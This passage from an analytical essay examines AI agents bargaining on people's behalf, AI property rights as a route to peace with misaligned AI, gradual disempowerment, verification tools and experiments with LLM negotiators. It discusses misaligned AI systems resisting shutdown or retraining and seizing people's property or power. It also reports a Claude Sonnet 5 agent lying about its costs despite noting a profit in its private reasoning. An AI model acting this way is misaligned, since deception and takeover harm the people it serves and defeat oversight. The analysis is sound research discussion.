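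Riders lost far more when the simulated platform set fares itself. On the real platform, drivers bid for each trip and riders choose among the bids. Replacing this with uniform fares reduced riders' surplus by about a third, before the platform used any personal data. Control over the bargaining may therefore matter more than information about the buyers. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that agents could greatly reduce platforms' power over their users.

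A buyer's agent can also refuse prices that take too much of the gain, but this can prevent worthwhile deals. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) shows that two agents can follow the same fairness rule and still fail to agree. Suppose both accept that the neighbour should keep a quarter of what quiet is worth to her. The owner's agent estimates that value at 180, so it asks for 135. Her agent estimates it at 140, so it will pay no more than 105. They make no deal, even though any price between 100 and 140 would benefit both sides if her agent is right.

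### Assigning rights and sharing out money

Krier's main answer to unequal starting points is to leave the choice of rights to democratic politics. A legislature has a better claim to make that choice than an agent or a software company. But when it gives the right to either the factory or the poor household, it also decides whether there will be noise, because no later deal between them will change the outcome.

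Data protection law shows how much the choice of who holds a right can matter. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that American law generally lets companies decide on unforeseen uses of personal data, European law lets individuals decide, and some other systems use intermediaries. These choices have produced lasting differences, partly because negotiating with millions of people is expensive. Agents could reduce that expense, but people would still differ in what they can afford to pay or refuse.

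Krier proposes starting from the rights that courts have established. This lets people keep plans they made under the existing rules, but it also preserves any unfairness in those rules, and trade may not correct it. If the law has always favoured the factory, the poor household can offer only 150 to change that.

Krier's publicly funded agents would not solve this problem, because a free agent could negotiate well for the household and still have only 150 to offer. Cash would help more. With 600 a week to spend instead of 200, the household would pay up to 450 for quiet, enough to buy it from the factory. But an extra 400 a week is a much larger commitment than a software voucher. Richer people might also have better agents, a problem that *Agentic Inequality* (2025) examines.

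Bidding credits deal with unequal wealth more directly. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same amount of a special currency, which their agents could use to bid for shared resources. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose test of fairness is that nobody would prefer another person's resources and unspent currency to their own. With equal credits, a poor household that badly needed a resource could outbid a rich one that only mildly wanted it.

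Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents might still bid better, and that people without agents would need some other protection. Credits would also lose much of their purpose if people could freely sell them, since a poor household might sell its credits to pay the rent. Many of Krier's examples also involve a business, and giving every person the same allowance does not determine how many credits a factory should get, or how to compare those credits with the 400 a week it earns at night.

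### Who decides what is for sale

Krier would settle some questions by equal votes instead of money. Suppose five households share a courtyard where children play. One household has 10,000 a week to spend, mildly prefers silence, and would pay up to 500 a week for it. The other four have 200 a week each and would each pay at most 100, half their budget, to let the games continue. If the households bid, silence wins by 500 to 400, even though four of the five would vote against it.

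But a vote here, as among the ten landowners, doesn't measure how strongly people feel. With credits or payments, a household whose child had nowhere else to play could show how much the games mattered to it.

Neither bidding nor voting is a neutral way to choose between the two. If the households bid over which method to use, wealthier households again have more influence. If they vote on it, the majority can choose the method that suits it. Krier already relies on democratic politics to assign rights, so, to be consistent, politics should also decide which questions people may settle with money. Companies and residents would have a reason to lobby over that decision, much as they lobby planning authorities now.

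Agents could help a council make this decision by asking people what they would pay for a right and what they would demand to give it up. When the two figures are close, as with the noisy fan, assigning the right mostly determines who pays, and bargaining may be a reasonable way to settle the dispute. When they are as far apart as 150 and 600, assigning the right may decide the outcome, so residents have a stronger case for a vote. But people who didn't want a question settled by bargaining would then have a reason to exaggerate the gap.

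## The objection that AI systems with rights of their own would outbargain people

Unequal starting points matter even more when AI systems bargain for themselves. An AI system that owned a factory might make every worthwhile deal with its neighbours and still leave them with very little, because how the two sides divide the gains depends on what each could get without a deal.

### Dividing 100 between people and AI systems

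In 1950 the mathematician John Nash asked what division two bargainers should reach. He required it to waste nothing, to treat two sides in identical positions identically, to be unaffected by the units in which each side measures its benefits, and to stay the same if options the two would not have chosen were removed. Nash proved that only one rule meets all four conditions. This rule, called the Nash bargaining solution, picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement points.

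Suppose people and AI systems have 100 to divide, and would get *h* and *a* respectively without a deal. If people receive *x*, the rule maximises (*x* − *h*)(100 − *x* − *a*). This product is largest when both sides gain equally compared with no deal, so people receive *h* plus half of what remains after subtracting *h* and *a* from 100.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, imagine a war that would destroy 20 of the 100 and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40 from fighting. A deal saves the 20, which Nash's rule splits equally, so each side ends up with 50. The other two rows of the table show what happens as AI systems become stronger and lose less in wars against people.

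| People without a deal | AI systems without a deal | Saved by a deal | People with a deal | AI systems with a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 85 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 0 | 95 | 5 | 2.5 | 97.5 |

All three deals are efficient, since the two sides split the whole 100. People also do better in every row than they would by refusing. In the last row, even a perfect negotiator could not get people more than 5, because the AI systems would rather fight than accept less than 95.

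In the earlier factory dispute, the law set the disagreement point, because a court would enforce a household's right to quiet. If AI systems could defy the court, the household would have only what it could defend. The argument for AI rights is that such rights would give AI systems a reason to keep obeying the law, so nobody's share would depend on who would win a war.

### Peace through small trades

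Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, consider AI systems that have goals their makers do not want, can plan strategically, and have some chance, but no certainty, of winning a conflict. Under current law, such a system is the property of the company that made it. The company would want to shut it down or retrain it, because a system that shares 40 percent of the company's goals is worth less than a replacement that shares 80 percent. The system would foresee this and resist, and the state would side with the company.

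Salib and Goldstein model relations between people and AI systems as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best by attacking the other, though both would be better off if neither did. If the two sides leave each other alone, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with a total of 2,000 instead of 6,000.

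The obvious legal remedies do not work well in this model. Punishment cannot deter a system that already expects to be shut down. A treaty against attacking would be unenforceable, because a successful attack would leave no court to hear the case. A legal right not to be deleted could keep the peace if it left AI systems with more than 1,000 and people with more than 3,000. That is possible when a one-sided attack yields 5,000 in total, but not when it yields 3,999. Such a right would also burden people, so AI systems would have reason to expect them to withdraw it.

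Trade adds to what the two sides have. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time, under a contract small enough for an ordinary court to enforce. In the model, each side gains 3 from every trade, so after 1,667 trades each has 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking. Salib and Goldstein therefore want AI systems to be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI system with wealth also has something to lose, so the law could then impose duties on it, such as a ban on buying weapons. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems a right to privacy, to copy themselves freely or to improve themselves.

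Some evidence from human societies supports this. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But neither group in these studies was about to become useless to the other.

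The model also requires both sides to be patient. Salib and Goldstein write that impatience would generally just increase the number of trades required. But if each trade is worth at least 0.06 percent less than the one before, the total value of the trades never passes 5,000, however long trading continues. With one trade a day, that decline is equivalent to discounting the future by about 20 percent a year. Expecting trade to end has the same effect as impatience, so a side that saw a 20 percent chance each year of losing its trading partner would have little reason to keep the peace. With thousands of trades a day, a yearly discount or risk of 20 percent would hardly matter.

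Each side also has to trust the other, because attacking is still the best response to an attack. If peace is worth 5,001, a side should attack when it thinks the chance of the other attacking is more than about one in a thousand. If peace is worth 10,000, it should keep trading unless that chance exceeds 83 percent. Salib and Goldstein accept that the two sides could still go to war, and see legal rights partly as a way for people to show that they intend to trade.

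### Property that AI systems would want to protect

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AI systems could have reason to leave people's property alone even if human work became worthless. In the future he describes, people live on income from land and shares while AI systems do all the work. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers.

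He asks why the other 49 American states do not seize Alaska's property, which is worth about $1 trillion. They could amend the constitution to allow it, and would easily win a war. His main answer is that everyone else would then fear that their own property would be taken next, and would stop investing. An AI system with savings would have the same worry. Even one that cared only about paperclips could work, invest its wages and buy paperclips, which would be safer than a revolution.

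Suppose an AI system owns property worth 100 and would gain 2 by joining other AI systems in seizing everything people own. It does better to leave people alone if joining would raise its own chance of later losing everything by more than 2 percentage points. The incentive to join shrinks as people own less compared with AI systems, so by this reasoning people might be safest when they are relatively poor.

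Critics dispute Salib and Goldstein's claim that people will keep a comparative advantage at some kinds of work, and Assadi's claim that AI systems would fear being expropriated next. The speed at which power shifts matters to both arguments, because each requires a period in which AI systems still depend on others.

### Whether human work would keep its value

People could sell land and computers to AI systems only once, so Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would fail unless people also had work to sell. They think people might still have some, even if AI systems become better at every task, because of comparative advantage. It can make sense to hire someone less skilled than you for a task if your own time is worth more elsewhere.

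In their example, Alice is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Doing the return herself would cost Alice $500 in lost fees, so she hires Betty.

An AI system can gain time by running more copies of itself, but it may run short of chips. Salib and Goldstein imagine one that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. Any chip that steers a repair robot is unavailable for that search, while people can live without advanced chips, so the system might pay people well to maintain its servers. But people need energy to live, so if energy were the scarce resource, the system would do better to seize the power supply and let them starve.

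Comparative advantage also does not guarantee a living wage. Alice would pay Betty at most $500, the cost of doing the job herself. If she could rent a copy of herself for $50 an hour, she would pay Betty no more than $25. The wage for human work could likewise fall to the cost of running one more AI system, which might be less than a person needs for food and housing. Salib and Goldstein's answer depends on chips remaining scarce enough to make running extra copies expensive. That scarcity could last a long time, but it could end as factories make more chips and developers need fewer of them for each task.

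### Whether people would be a precedent

In episode 48 of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, the host, Daniel Filan, questioned whether Assadi's reasons for protecting property would cover people who produce nothing. Seizing one worker's savings discourages others from working, but people living on dividends would have no work to give up. AI systems might protect only people who were useful.

Assadi answered that such a rule would threaten AI systems too. Newer systems would make older ones obsolete, and the older ones would live on their savings, like people. Filan asked about AI systems so advanced that nothing could replace them. Assadi replied that these might still need the work of lesser systems, which could strike or demand higher pay if they expected to be next. Filan pointed out that AI systems have more to gain from conquest than people do, since a victor could run copies of itself on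 the computers it captured. Assadi thought the losers might destroy the computers first.

The historical evidence for this argument is mixed. In its support, Assadi told AXRP that industrial output fell by 80 percent when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned crops after 1917. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, and the Bolsheviks were taking property from the people who grew the food and ran the factories. The collapse is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if AI systems took property from people whose work they did not need.

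The United States' treatment of the Cherokee is a closer parallel. The Cherokee had adopted modern farming and signed treaties, but Andrew Jackson's government took their land anyway. Assadi considers this irrational because it gave other tribes less reason to trust American offers, which made later wars more costly. But those costs did not protect the Cherokee. He thinks Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy made economic sense, though he does not call it just. Tribes would switch to farming that needed perhaps a tenth of their land and give up the rest in partly coerced sales. AI systems could make people similar offers without formally abolishing anyone's property rights.

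Assadi replies that the worst seizures usually happened between societies that had never shared a legal system, whereas AI systems would develop within ours. Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but it does not take his cart. This comparison assumes that a state will protect the seller.

AI systems might also agree on a rule that only AI systems can own property. Assadi concedes that systems able to coordinate perfectly would not need our property rights, but he expects them to keep secrets and break promises much as people do. But a ban on human property might not require perfect coordination. It would be enough for most AI systems to believe that only people would have their property seized. Assadi thinks AI systems are more likely to unite against people if the law denies all of them rights, as slaves united in past revolts. This is a good reason to grant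 them rights, but they could still unite later for some other reason.

### What a settlement with a misaligned AI would be worth

Suppose a misaligned AI system, meaning one whose goals conflict with people's, is able to remove them, and neither trade with people nor fear of them gives it a reason to spare them any longer. It might still prefer to settle, because fighting would waste resources it could use. People could demand at most what it would lose by fighting.

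Supporters of this idea point out that a tiny share of an enormous economy could make everyone rich. If the economy grew a hundredfold, 2.5 percent of it would be two and a half times what the world produces now. But people would get that share only if the cost of fighting them grew in proportion to the economy. If the 100 in the table became 10,000 and a war still cost the AI system only 5, the disagreement points would be 0 and 9,995, and people would still receive 2.5.

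People could ask for more if they could destroy things the AI system valued. Salib and Goldstein suggest a "dead-hand system" that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. This might harm the AI system a great deal and people much less. A richer AI system would have more to lose from sabotage, but it could also spend more on guarding its factories and spread them more widely.

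A settlement would also have to cover what people need to live. If everyone lived as densely as people do in Bangladesh, homes and towns would take up about 4 percent of the world's land, but farming now uses about a third. That land might be most valuable to an expanding AI system at the start, when any delay slows all its later growth. A settlement could therefore be better for both sides than war and still be too small to support everyone alive. An AI system's preference for settling over fighting is a weak reason to risk building a misaligned one, because people would give up what they have now.

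Expecting a worse settlement later can also lead people to start a war. If they can expect 40 from fighting today but only 2.5 from a future settlement, they have a reason to attack now, unless the AI system can bind itself to better terms. The AI system would know this and might attack first. Salib and Goldstein believe that the growing gains from trade would outweigh this danger, but those gains again depend on people having something to sell.

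### How fast power shifts

Assadi accepts that property rights would not restrain a single AI system that quickly outgrew the rest of the economy, because it would need nobody else. This could happen if AI systems improved their own software in a rapid feedback loop. He puts the chance of that at 5 to 10 percent, because progress has also depended on more chips and data, which take longer to obtain. He told AXRP that the risk of human extinction or enslavement was perhaps 5 to 10 percent if AI systems had property rights, and about twice that if they did not.

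Salib and Goldstein likewise expect rights to make no difference to a system that can defeat people with almost no losses. A weaker system could use its rights to earn money and spend it on becoming that powerful, so they would forbid it to improve its own abilities without human oversight. That ban would have to be enforced on the systems that were becoming hardest to control.

A slow shift gives AI systems more time to become part of the existing economy, but it has its own dangers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that governments, companies and cultures have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people, who could move from the first row of the table to the last without a war or an AI rebellion. A company that keeps human managers may lose business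 to one that replaces them with AI, and a government that collects most of its taxes from AI companies has less need to please its citizens, as is already true of some oil states. Each change also makes the others harder to reverse, since companies influence politics and governments regulate companies.

People could lose their land even if no one revoked their legal titles. A government that no longer needed its citizens could tax their land until they had to sell it. AI systems could also outbid people for land and energy, as a rich household can outbid a poor one for quiet. Assadi himself told AXRP that he expects AI systems to own most property eventually, because they will earn higher wages and invest them.

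Salib and Goldstein observe that foreign companies cannot vote, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property rights become worthless, because doing so would destroy the gains from dealing with them. They suggest that AI systems might likewise be secure without political rights. If AI systems came to control the government, then by the same reasoning people's property would be safe only as long as AI systems gained from trading with people.

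## Whether agents can prove what their principals want

Myerson and Satterthwaite's result would no longer apply if the neighbour's agent could prove that quiet is worth 160 a week to the neighbour, and the owner's agent could prove that the night shift earns 100. Supporters of agent bargaining hope for something like this. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make it easier to find out what people want, and Obadia imagines agents that hold their users' private information and negotiate and verify for them. But an agent that has learned what its user wants must still convince an opponent who expects it to lie.

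The agent also needs a reason to tell the truth, since an owner who knew her figure could ask for nearly all of it. Most of the techniques researchers have proposed make it safer to reveal a figure, but it is harder to make the figure believable.

### Showing a figure and then forgetting it

The economist Kenneth Arrow noticed that information is hard to sell, because a buyer wants to inspect it before paying and has no need to pay afterwards. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) propose using agents that can provably forget. The buyer first puts the price in escrow. The buyer's agent then inspects the information inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot look into. If the buyer wants the information, the seller gets the money. Otherwise the program running the agent deletes the information and the buyer gets a refund.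 The hardware gives the seller cryptographic evidence of which program is running, so the seller can check in advance that it will delete declined information.

Such hardware already exists, and on one type of Nvidia chip the protection slows the work by less than 7 percent. But researchers have extracted secrets from sealed environments by measuring timing and patterns of memory use.

Schlegel and Sun suggest that bargainers would share more if the other side could use the information only once. In the factory dispute, the two agents could compare figures inside the sealed environment and erase them if they reached no deal, so the owner could not use the neighbour's figure against her next month. But his agent can still use it against her in the current negotiation, by asking for 159 after seeing that her figure is 160.

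The agents could prevent this by agreeing beforehand on a program that sets the price halfway between their figures and then deletes the figures, whether or not they are true. With honest figures of 100 and 160, she would pay 130. But if she had told her agent that quiet was worth 120, she would pay only 110. The owner has a similar reason to overstate the other figure, and when both misstate their figures, some worthwhile deals fail.

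A party can also gain by forgetting, at the other's expense. In an example from Schlegel and Sun, a pharmacist offers a customer a pill on each of two days. The pill is worth the same to the customer on both days, and the pharmacist considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A pharmacist who remembers the customer charges 0.3 on the first day, then 0.6 if he bought and 0.3 if he did not. Customers who value the pill at between 0.3 and 0.6 refuse it on the first day to keep the later price low, and the pharmacist earns 0.45 on average. A pharmacist who provably forgets charges 0.5 each day and earns 0.5 on average. By the same figures, the customer's average gain falls from 0.325 to 0.25, a loss larger than the pharmacist's gain.

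### Programs that disclose only to each other

Another proposal relies on programs that can read each other's code. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz showed how this could solve a prisoner's dilemma. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical and defects otherwise. Neither player can then gain by submitting a different program.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends the idea to private information. Each program first checks whether its opponent is the program the parties expect. If it is, the two reveal their principals' information and carry out the efficient deal. If not, the program reveals nothing and adopts the strategy that leaves its opponent worst off.

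The condition matters because revealing true information can be dangerous. Suppose a country could avoid a war by letting a rival's inspectors see how strong its army is, but the inspectors would also discover the army's weak point. The country may refuse the inspection and end up fighting. With conditional disclosure, it would admit the inspectors only if the rival's program had already committed the rival not to exploit the weak point.

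DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can reach every efficient outcome that leaves each party no worse off than the others could force it to be. They avoid Myerson and Satterthwaite's conclusion by assuming that nobody can disclose a false figure, which lets them drop the requirement that honesty be each party's best choice. They describe the programs' abilities as "inaccessible to current systems" and present the result as an upper limit on cooperation.

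Even these abilities would not determine how the gains are divided. If the owner has the right to make noise, the theorem allows a price of 101 and a price of 159 equally. By reading the code of the neighbour's agent, the owner could confirm that it reports the figure the neighbour gave it, but not that the figure is true.

### What a cryptographic proof covers

A commitment scheme is a cryptographic version of a sealed envelope. As *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) explains, the sender first commits to a value without revealing anything about it, and later reveals it in a way that guarantees it is the same value. The neighbour's and the owner's agents could both commit to a figure before either reveals one, so neither could adjust its figure after seeing the other's. But the neighbour could still have her agent commit to a false figure, such as 120.

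Secure multi-party computation lets people calculate a result from their secrets without revealing them to anyone. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *LLMs as trusted mediators a path beyond coordination*, compares it to a perfectly trustworthy person named Tony, who receives everyone's secrets and announces only the result. Agents could use it to learn whether a worthwhile deal exists, and at what price, while revealing nothing else directly. According to the post, these methods suit well-defined calculations better than the open-ended reasoning of a real negotiation.

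These tools replace a mediator whom both sides would otherwise have to trust. But Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that efficient bargaining fails even with a mediator who keeps every secret and never makes a mistake. The tools can prove that a program calculated the price correctly from the figures it received, but not that 120 is the most the neighbour would pay.

To prove what its principal wants, an agent needs evidence from outside the negotiation. The owner's profit leaves traces in orders, wages and electricity bills, and a bank or tax office could sign some of these records. There are fewer records of how much the neighbour values quiet. Her agent might offer months of private conversations as evidence, but if she expected this, she could play down the noise in them. Money she spent on double glazing before the dispute began would be more convincing, though it would give only a rough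 idea of what quiet is worth to her.

Proving one of the two figures can be enough. If the owner proves that the shift earns 100 and the neighbour's agent makes the final offer, the agent can offer 101 whenever quiet is worth more than that to her. Almost every worthwhile deal then goes ahead, although her figure stays private. But the owner gains only 1 from each deal, so he would probably not disclose his accounts unless the law required it.

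### Verifying an estimate and verifying a rule

Xie distinguishes between a pricing agent proving that it received certain evidence about a buyer's value and proving that it followed a promised pricing rule. In the earlier example based on Xie's model, the two agents applied the same rule to different estimates, so the owner's agent asked for 135 and the neighbour's agent would pay no more than 105. Proof that the owner's agent followed the rule would confirm that 135 is three-quarters of its estimate of 180, but the deal would still fail. Proof of the evidence behind that estimate might save the deal if it persuaded the neighbour's agent to raise its own estimate.

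The same proof can also just raise the price. Suppose the owner would have accepted 105 without it, which is still more than the shift earns. If the proof persuades the neighbour's agent to pay 135, the neighbour pays 30 more to stop a shift that would have stopped anyway. Xie finds that sellers may invest too much in verification when it mainly justifies higher prices, and too little when it mainly saves buyers the cost of checking.

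Being able to prove one's own figure can also be a disadvantage. Suppose quiet is worth 160 to the neighbour. If she cannot prove this, the owner asks for 150 and she gains 10. If she can prove it, he may treat silence as a sign that quiet is worth 200 to her and ask for that much. Proving her figure then only lowers the price to about 160, which leaves her almost no gain. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds more generally that a party who can disclose evidence may end up worse off than one who cannot.

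Proof that an agent followed its rule is more promising. In one of Xie's numerical examples, a buyer who cannot check the seller's conduct tells her agent to insist on keeping 25 percent of the estimated value, and the seller lets his agent charge whatever earns the most. Once the seller can prove that his agent followed a restrained rule, he chooses such a rule and the buyer lowers her demand to 5 percent. The seller's payoff rises from 0.85 to 1.10 before the cost of the proof. Xie chose the numbers to show that this can happen and has not tested the model on real agents.

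### Giving agents the true figures

Experimenters can avoid the problem of proof by telling agents the truth about each other. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) did this with ten language models, from GPT-5 mini (August 2025) to 2026 models such as GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Copies of the same model bargained with each other, each instructed to maximise its own gain. Some agents knew only their own figures, some had partial information about the others, and some knew every figure exactly.

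In the simplest game, a buyer and a seller alternated offers for one item. The seller's cost and the buyer's value both lay between 20 and 100, and there was always a price worthwhile to both. With partial information, a verifier confirmed that such a price existed. Each model played 15 pairs of costs and values at each level of information, once with the seller starting and once with the buyer. Any deal captures the whole gain, so the agreement rate equals the average share of the possible gains that the agents realised.

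In another game, two agents exchanged two kinds of goods, and partial information meant knowing which kind the other agent preferred. The third game was an auction in which three buyers and three sellers each named one price. In the auction, partial information meant knowing how the buyers' values ranked and how the sellers' costs ranked.

| Game | Model | Share of gains, partial information | Share of gains, exact figures |
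|---|---|---|---|
| One item, four messages | GPT-5.1 | 70% | 93% |
| One item, six messages | Grok 4.7 | 80% | 100% |
| Exchange of goods | GPT-6 Sol | 98% | 91% |
| Exchange of goods | GPT-6 Luna | 69% | 79% |
| Exchange of goods | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% | 86% |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 99% | 91% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 64% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97% | 62% |

Agents that knew only their own values could make up for some of their ignorance by talking. When Erdogan and colleagues extended conversations about exchanges from two messages to twelve, GPT-5.1's share of the possible gains rose by 30.6 percentage points if the agents knew only their own values, but by 2.8 points if they knew everything. In one exchange between two Claude Sonnet 5 agents, partial information led to a better result than exact values. The agents captured all of the possible gains with partial information,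 75 percent with exact values, and 50 percent with no information about each other.

Exact figures led to more deals in the one-item games in the table, but the deals became very unequal. Erdogan and colleagues scored each deal from 0, when one side took everything, to 1 for an equal split. GPT-5.1's average score fell from 0.84 to 0.24, and Grok 4.7's from 0.89 to 0.17. A deal scoring 0.17 gives one side about 96 percent of the gain. In games limited to two messages, GPT-5.1 sellers who made the offer took an average of 97 percent of the gain when they knew the buyer's value and 69 percent when they knew only that a deal was possible.

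In the auction, exact figures reduced the total gains for nine of the ten models. A seller who knows that a buyer values the item at 80 may ask for 75, while the buyer, who knows that it costs the seller 20, offers 25. They then miss a deal that both know is worthwhile. So even with perfect verification, agents would still have to divide the gains, which some of them did badly. In more complicated exchanges, with ten kinds of goods instead of two, exact figures raised the gains for nine models.

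The results also depended on who received the figures. Erdogan and colleagues gave them to another copy of the model, which acted as a mediator and proposed a trade that each side could privately accept or reject. With exact figures, the mediator achieved nearly all the possible gains for the four models tested, whereas agents bargaining directly over the same goods did better with partial information than with exact figures. This supports Schlegel and Sun's idea of showing figures to a sealed program, as long as the figures are true.

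Left to themselves, the agents did not always tell the truth. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of 22.4 and a GPT-5.1 buyer valued the item at 26.6. When the buyer offered 25, the seller replied that this was below its cost, although it had noted a profit of 2.6 in its private reasoning. The buyer believed the claim, and the seller later refused 26, so both got nothing. Erdogan and colleagues ran all the models at low reasoning effort. More careful agents might avoid such mistakes, but they might also lie more skilfully.

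### Trading without any proof

Agents can also learn about each other from the offers they accept and refuse. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player had a private value between 10 cents and a dollar for every other colour. Players took turns proposing trades, with nine turns in total, and earned money according to their gains. Language models from 2024 and a purpose-built statistical program then played the same games.

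| Traders | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Statistical program | 74% | 80% | 73% |

The percentages compare the groups' gains with those from the best allocation that a planner who knew every value could find without making anyone worse off. People fell well short of that allocation, which supports Rothschild's choice of people as the standard for agents. GPT-4o did about as well as people, but it often offered more chips than it asked for. The program's lead over people was statistically clear with three and four colours, but not with two.

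The program started with a range of possible values for each player and ruled out those that did not fit the player's decisions. If a player refused five green chips for four red ones, for example, the program ruled out any values that would have made the trade beneficial to that player. This worked because the programs played only with each other and always accepted a trade that benefited them. A strategic opponent could refuse a good trade to make its chips seem more valuable, and the program would then infer the wrong values.

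### A test in which lying pays

Erdogan and colleagues guaranteed that the figures they disclosed were true, while Qian and colleagues gave players no way to prove anything. A better test would let people instruct their agents as they liked, including falsely, and pay them for the result. Some agents could use sealed hardware, signed records and cryptographic proofs, while the others could only talk. If values were spread evenly over a known range, agents without verification could in theory achieve at most 84 percent of the possible gains. Verification would have helped if the agents with these tools achieved well over 84 percent, and well above the other group's share, even after people had had time to learn which lies worked.

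If the researchers assigned the values themselves, however, the test would show only whether agents can prove something already recorded. To test how much users value something like quiet, researchers could let the agents present their proofs and then, in a random half of cases, replace the negotiation with a fixed price chosen beforehand. Nobody gains by misrepresenting their value when the price is fixed. If an agent had "proved" that quiet was worth only 120 to its user, and she then bought it for 150, the proof was false.

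## Whether agents' promises hold

Two agents that know each other's true costs and values can still lose a worthwhile deal if one side has to spend money before the other pays. Suppose a supplier can spend $8,000 adapting a water treatment unit to one aquarium's tanks. This raises the unit's value to the aquarium from $10,000 to $22,000, but nobody else wants the unit. Once the supplier has spent the money, the aquarium can offer just $1,000. The supplier will accept, because refusing would increase its loss from $7,000 to $8,000. A supplier that foresees this won't adapt the unit, and the two sides will miss a net gain of $4,000.

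Economists call this problem hold-up. One party captures the value of money that the other has already spent, whereas a holdout refuses to sign. Hold-up can also arise in disputes over side effects. A factory owner might pay to modify his machines so that they can run quietly while his neighbour sleeps. Running them quietly then costs him nothing extra, so she can offer him very little for it.

### Solving the game backwards

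In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol play this game under different contracts. The buyer can see whether the seller has adapted the unit, but no court can verify it, so a contract cannot set a higher price for an adapted unit. To predict what each side will do, one works backwards from the last move. The figures below are in thousands of dollars.

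Without a contract, the buyer makes the only offer, and the seller does best to accept any positive price. The buyer therefore offers about 1 whether or not the seller has adapted the unit. Adapting would cost the seller 8 without raising the price, so the seller does not adapt. The seller ends up with 1 and the buyer with 9.

With a binding option, the buyer may buy the unit for 15 after seeing whether the seller has adapted it. If the buyer declines, no sale can ever take place. The buyer will pay 15 for an adapted unit, which is worth 22, but not for an unadapted one, which is worth 10. The seller therefore adapts, earning 15 − 8 = 7 instead of nothing, and the buyer also gains 7.

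A renegotiable option lets the buyer decline to pay 15 and then make its own offer. The buyer would rather offer 1, and a seller that has already spent 8 would accept. The seller foresees this, so in theory the option is no better than having no contract.

Yao and colleagues also tested a non-binding reference price of 15 and a contract that fixed the price at 15 whatever the seller did. A fixed price gives the seller no reason to adapt, so the buyer refuses to sign a contract to pay 15 for a unit worth 10.

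| Contract | Seller adapts in theory | Pairs of people | Pairs of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 41.5% | 0% |
| Reference price | no | not tested | 0% |
| Fixed price | no | 23.4% | 0% |
| Binding option | yes | 90.9% | 100% |
| Renegotiable option | no | 67.2% | 0% |

As the theory predicts, seller agents adapted the unit in all 288 games with a binding option and in none of the 864 games with a renegotiable option, a reference price or no contract.

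The figures for people come from *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2011), a laboratory experiment with 960 participants. The renegotiable option, which should have had no effect, raised investment by about 26 percentage points. Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that a contract can act as a reference point, influencing what each side feels entitled to. A buyer who has signed an option at 15 may then hesitate to offer 1. Concern for the other side's earnings would not by itself explain the increase, because the buyer is as free to set the price as without a contract.

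The sellers were right not to rely on the buyers' generosity. When Yao and colleagues asked the buyer agents directly what they would offer for a unit that the seller had already adapted, none offered more than 1, even when the researchers tripled the figures and the unit was worth 66.

### What the controls rule out

This behaviour persisted in a separate experiment in which Yao and colleagues removed a possible cause, the instruction telling each agent to maximise its side's profit. Sellers still adapted in every game with a binding option and in none of the games with a renegotiable option or no contract.

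The agents might also have been repeating a textbook answer. To check this, the researchers changed the numbers so that the buyer would use the option even without the adaptation, for example by setting a price of 10 for an unadapted unit worth 14. Adapting the unit would then only cost the seller money, and none of the 48 sellers in these games adapted it.

In another test, the buyer could invest before dealing with an automated pricing program. Opus and Sol invested only when they could set the price themselves, and they chose the most profitable level in all 768 decisions. Two smaller models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, also invested almost nothing when the program set the price. When they set it themselves, Haiku lost 23 percent of the best possible payoff and Luna lost 65 percent, partly because they offered too much. A better model can avoid these mistakes, but it will still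 refuse to invest when the other side could take the proceeds.

These results come from artificial conditions in which the agents knew every payoff and knew they would never meet again, and Sol played in every pairing. The human figures come from a different laboratory that used different rules. A supplier and customer who expect years of business together have more reason to treat each other well, and concern for their reputations could make them more likely to honor a contract they could renegotiate. Without a continuing relationship or a reputation to protect, a contract that works because people feel bound by its terms may give no protection when agents sign it.

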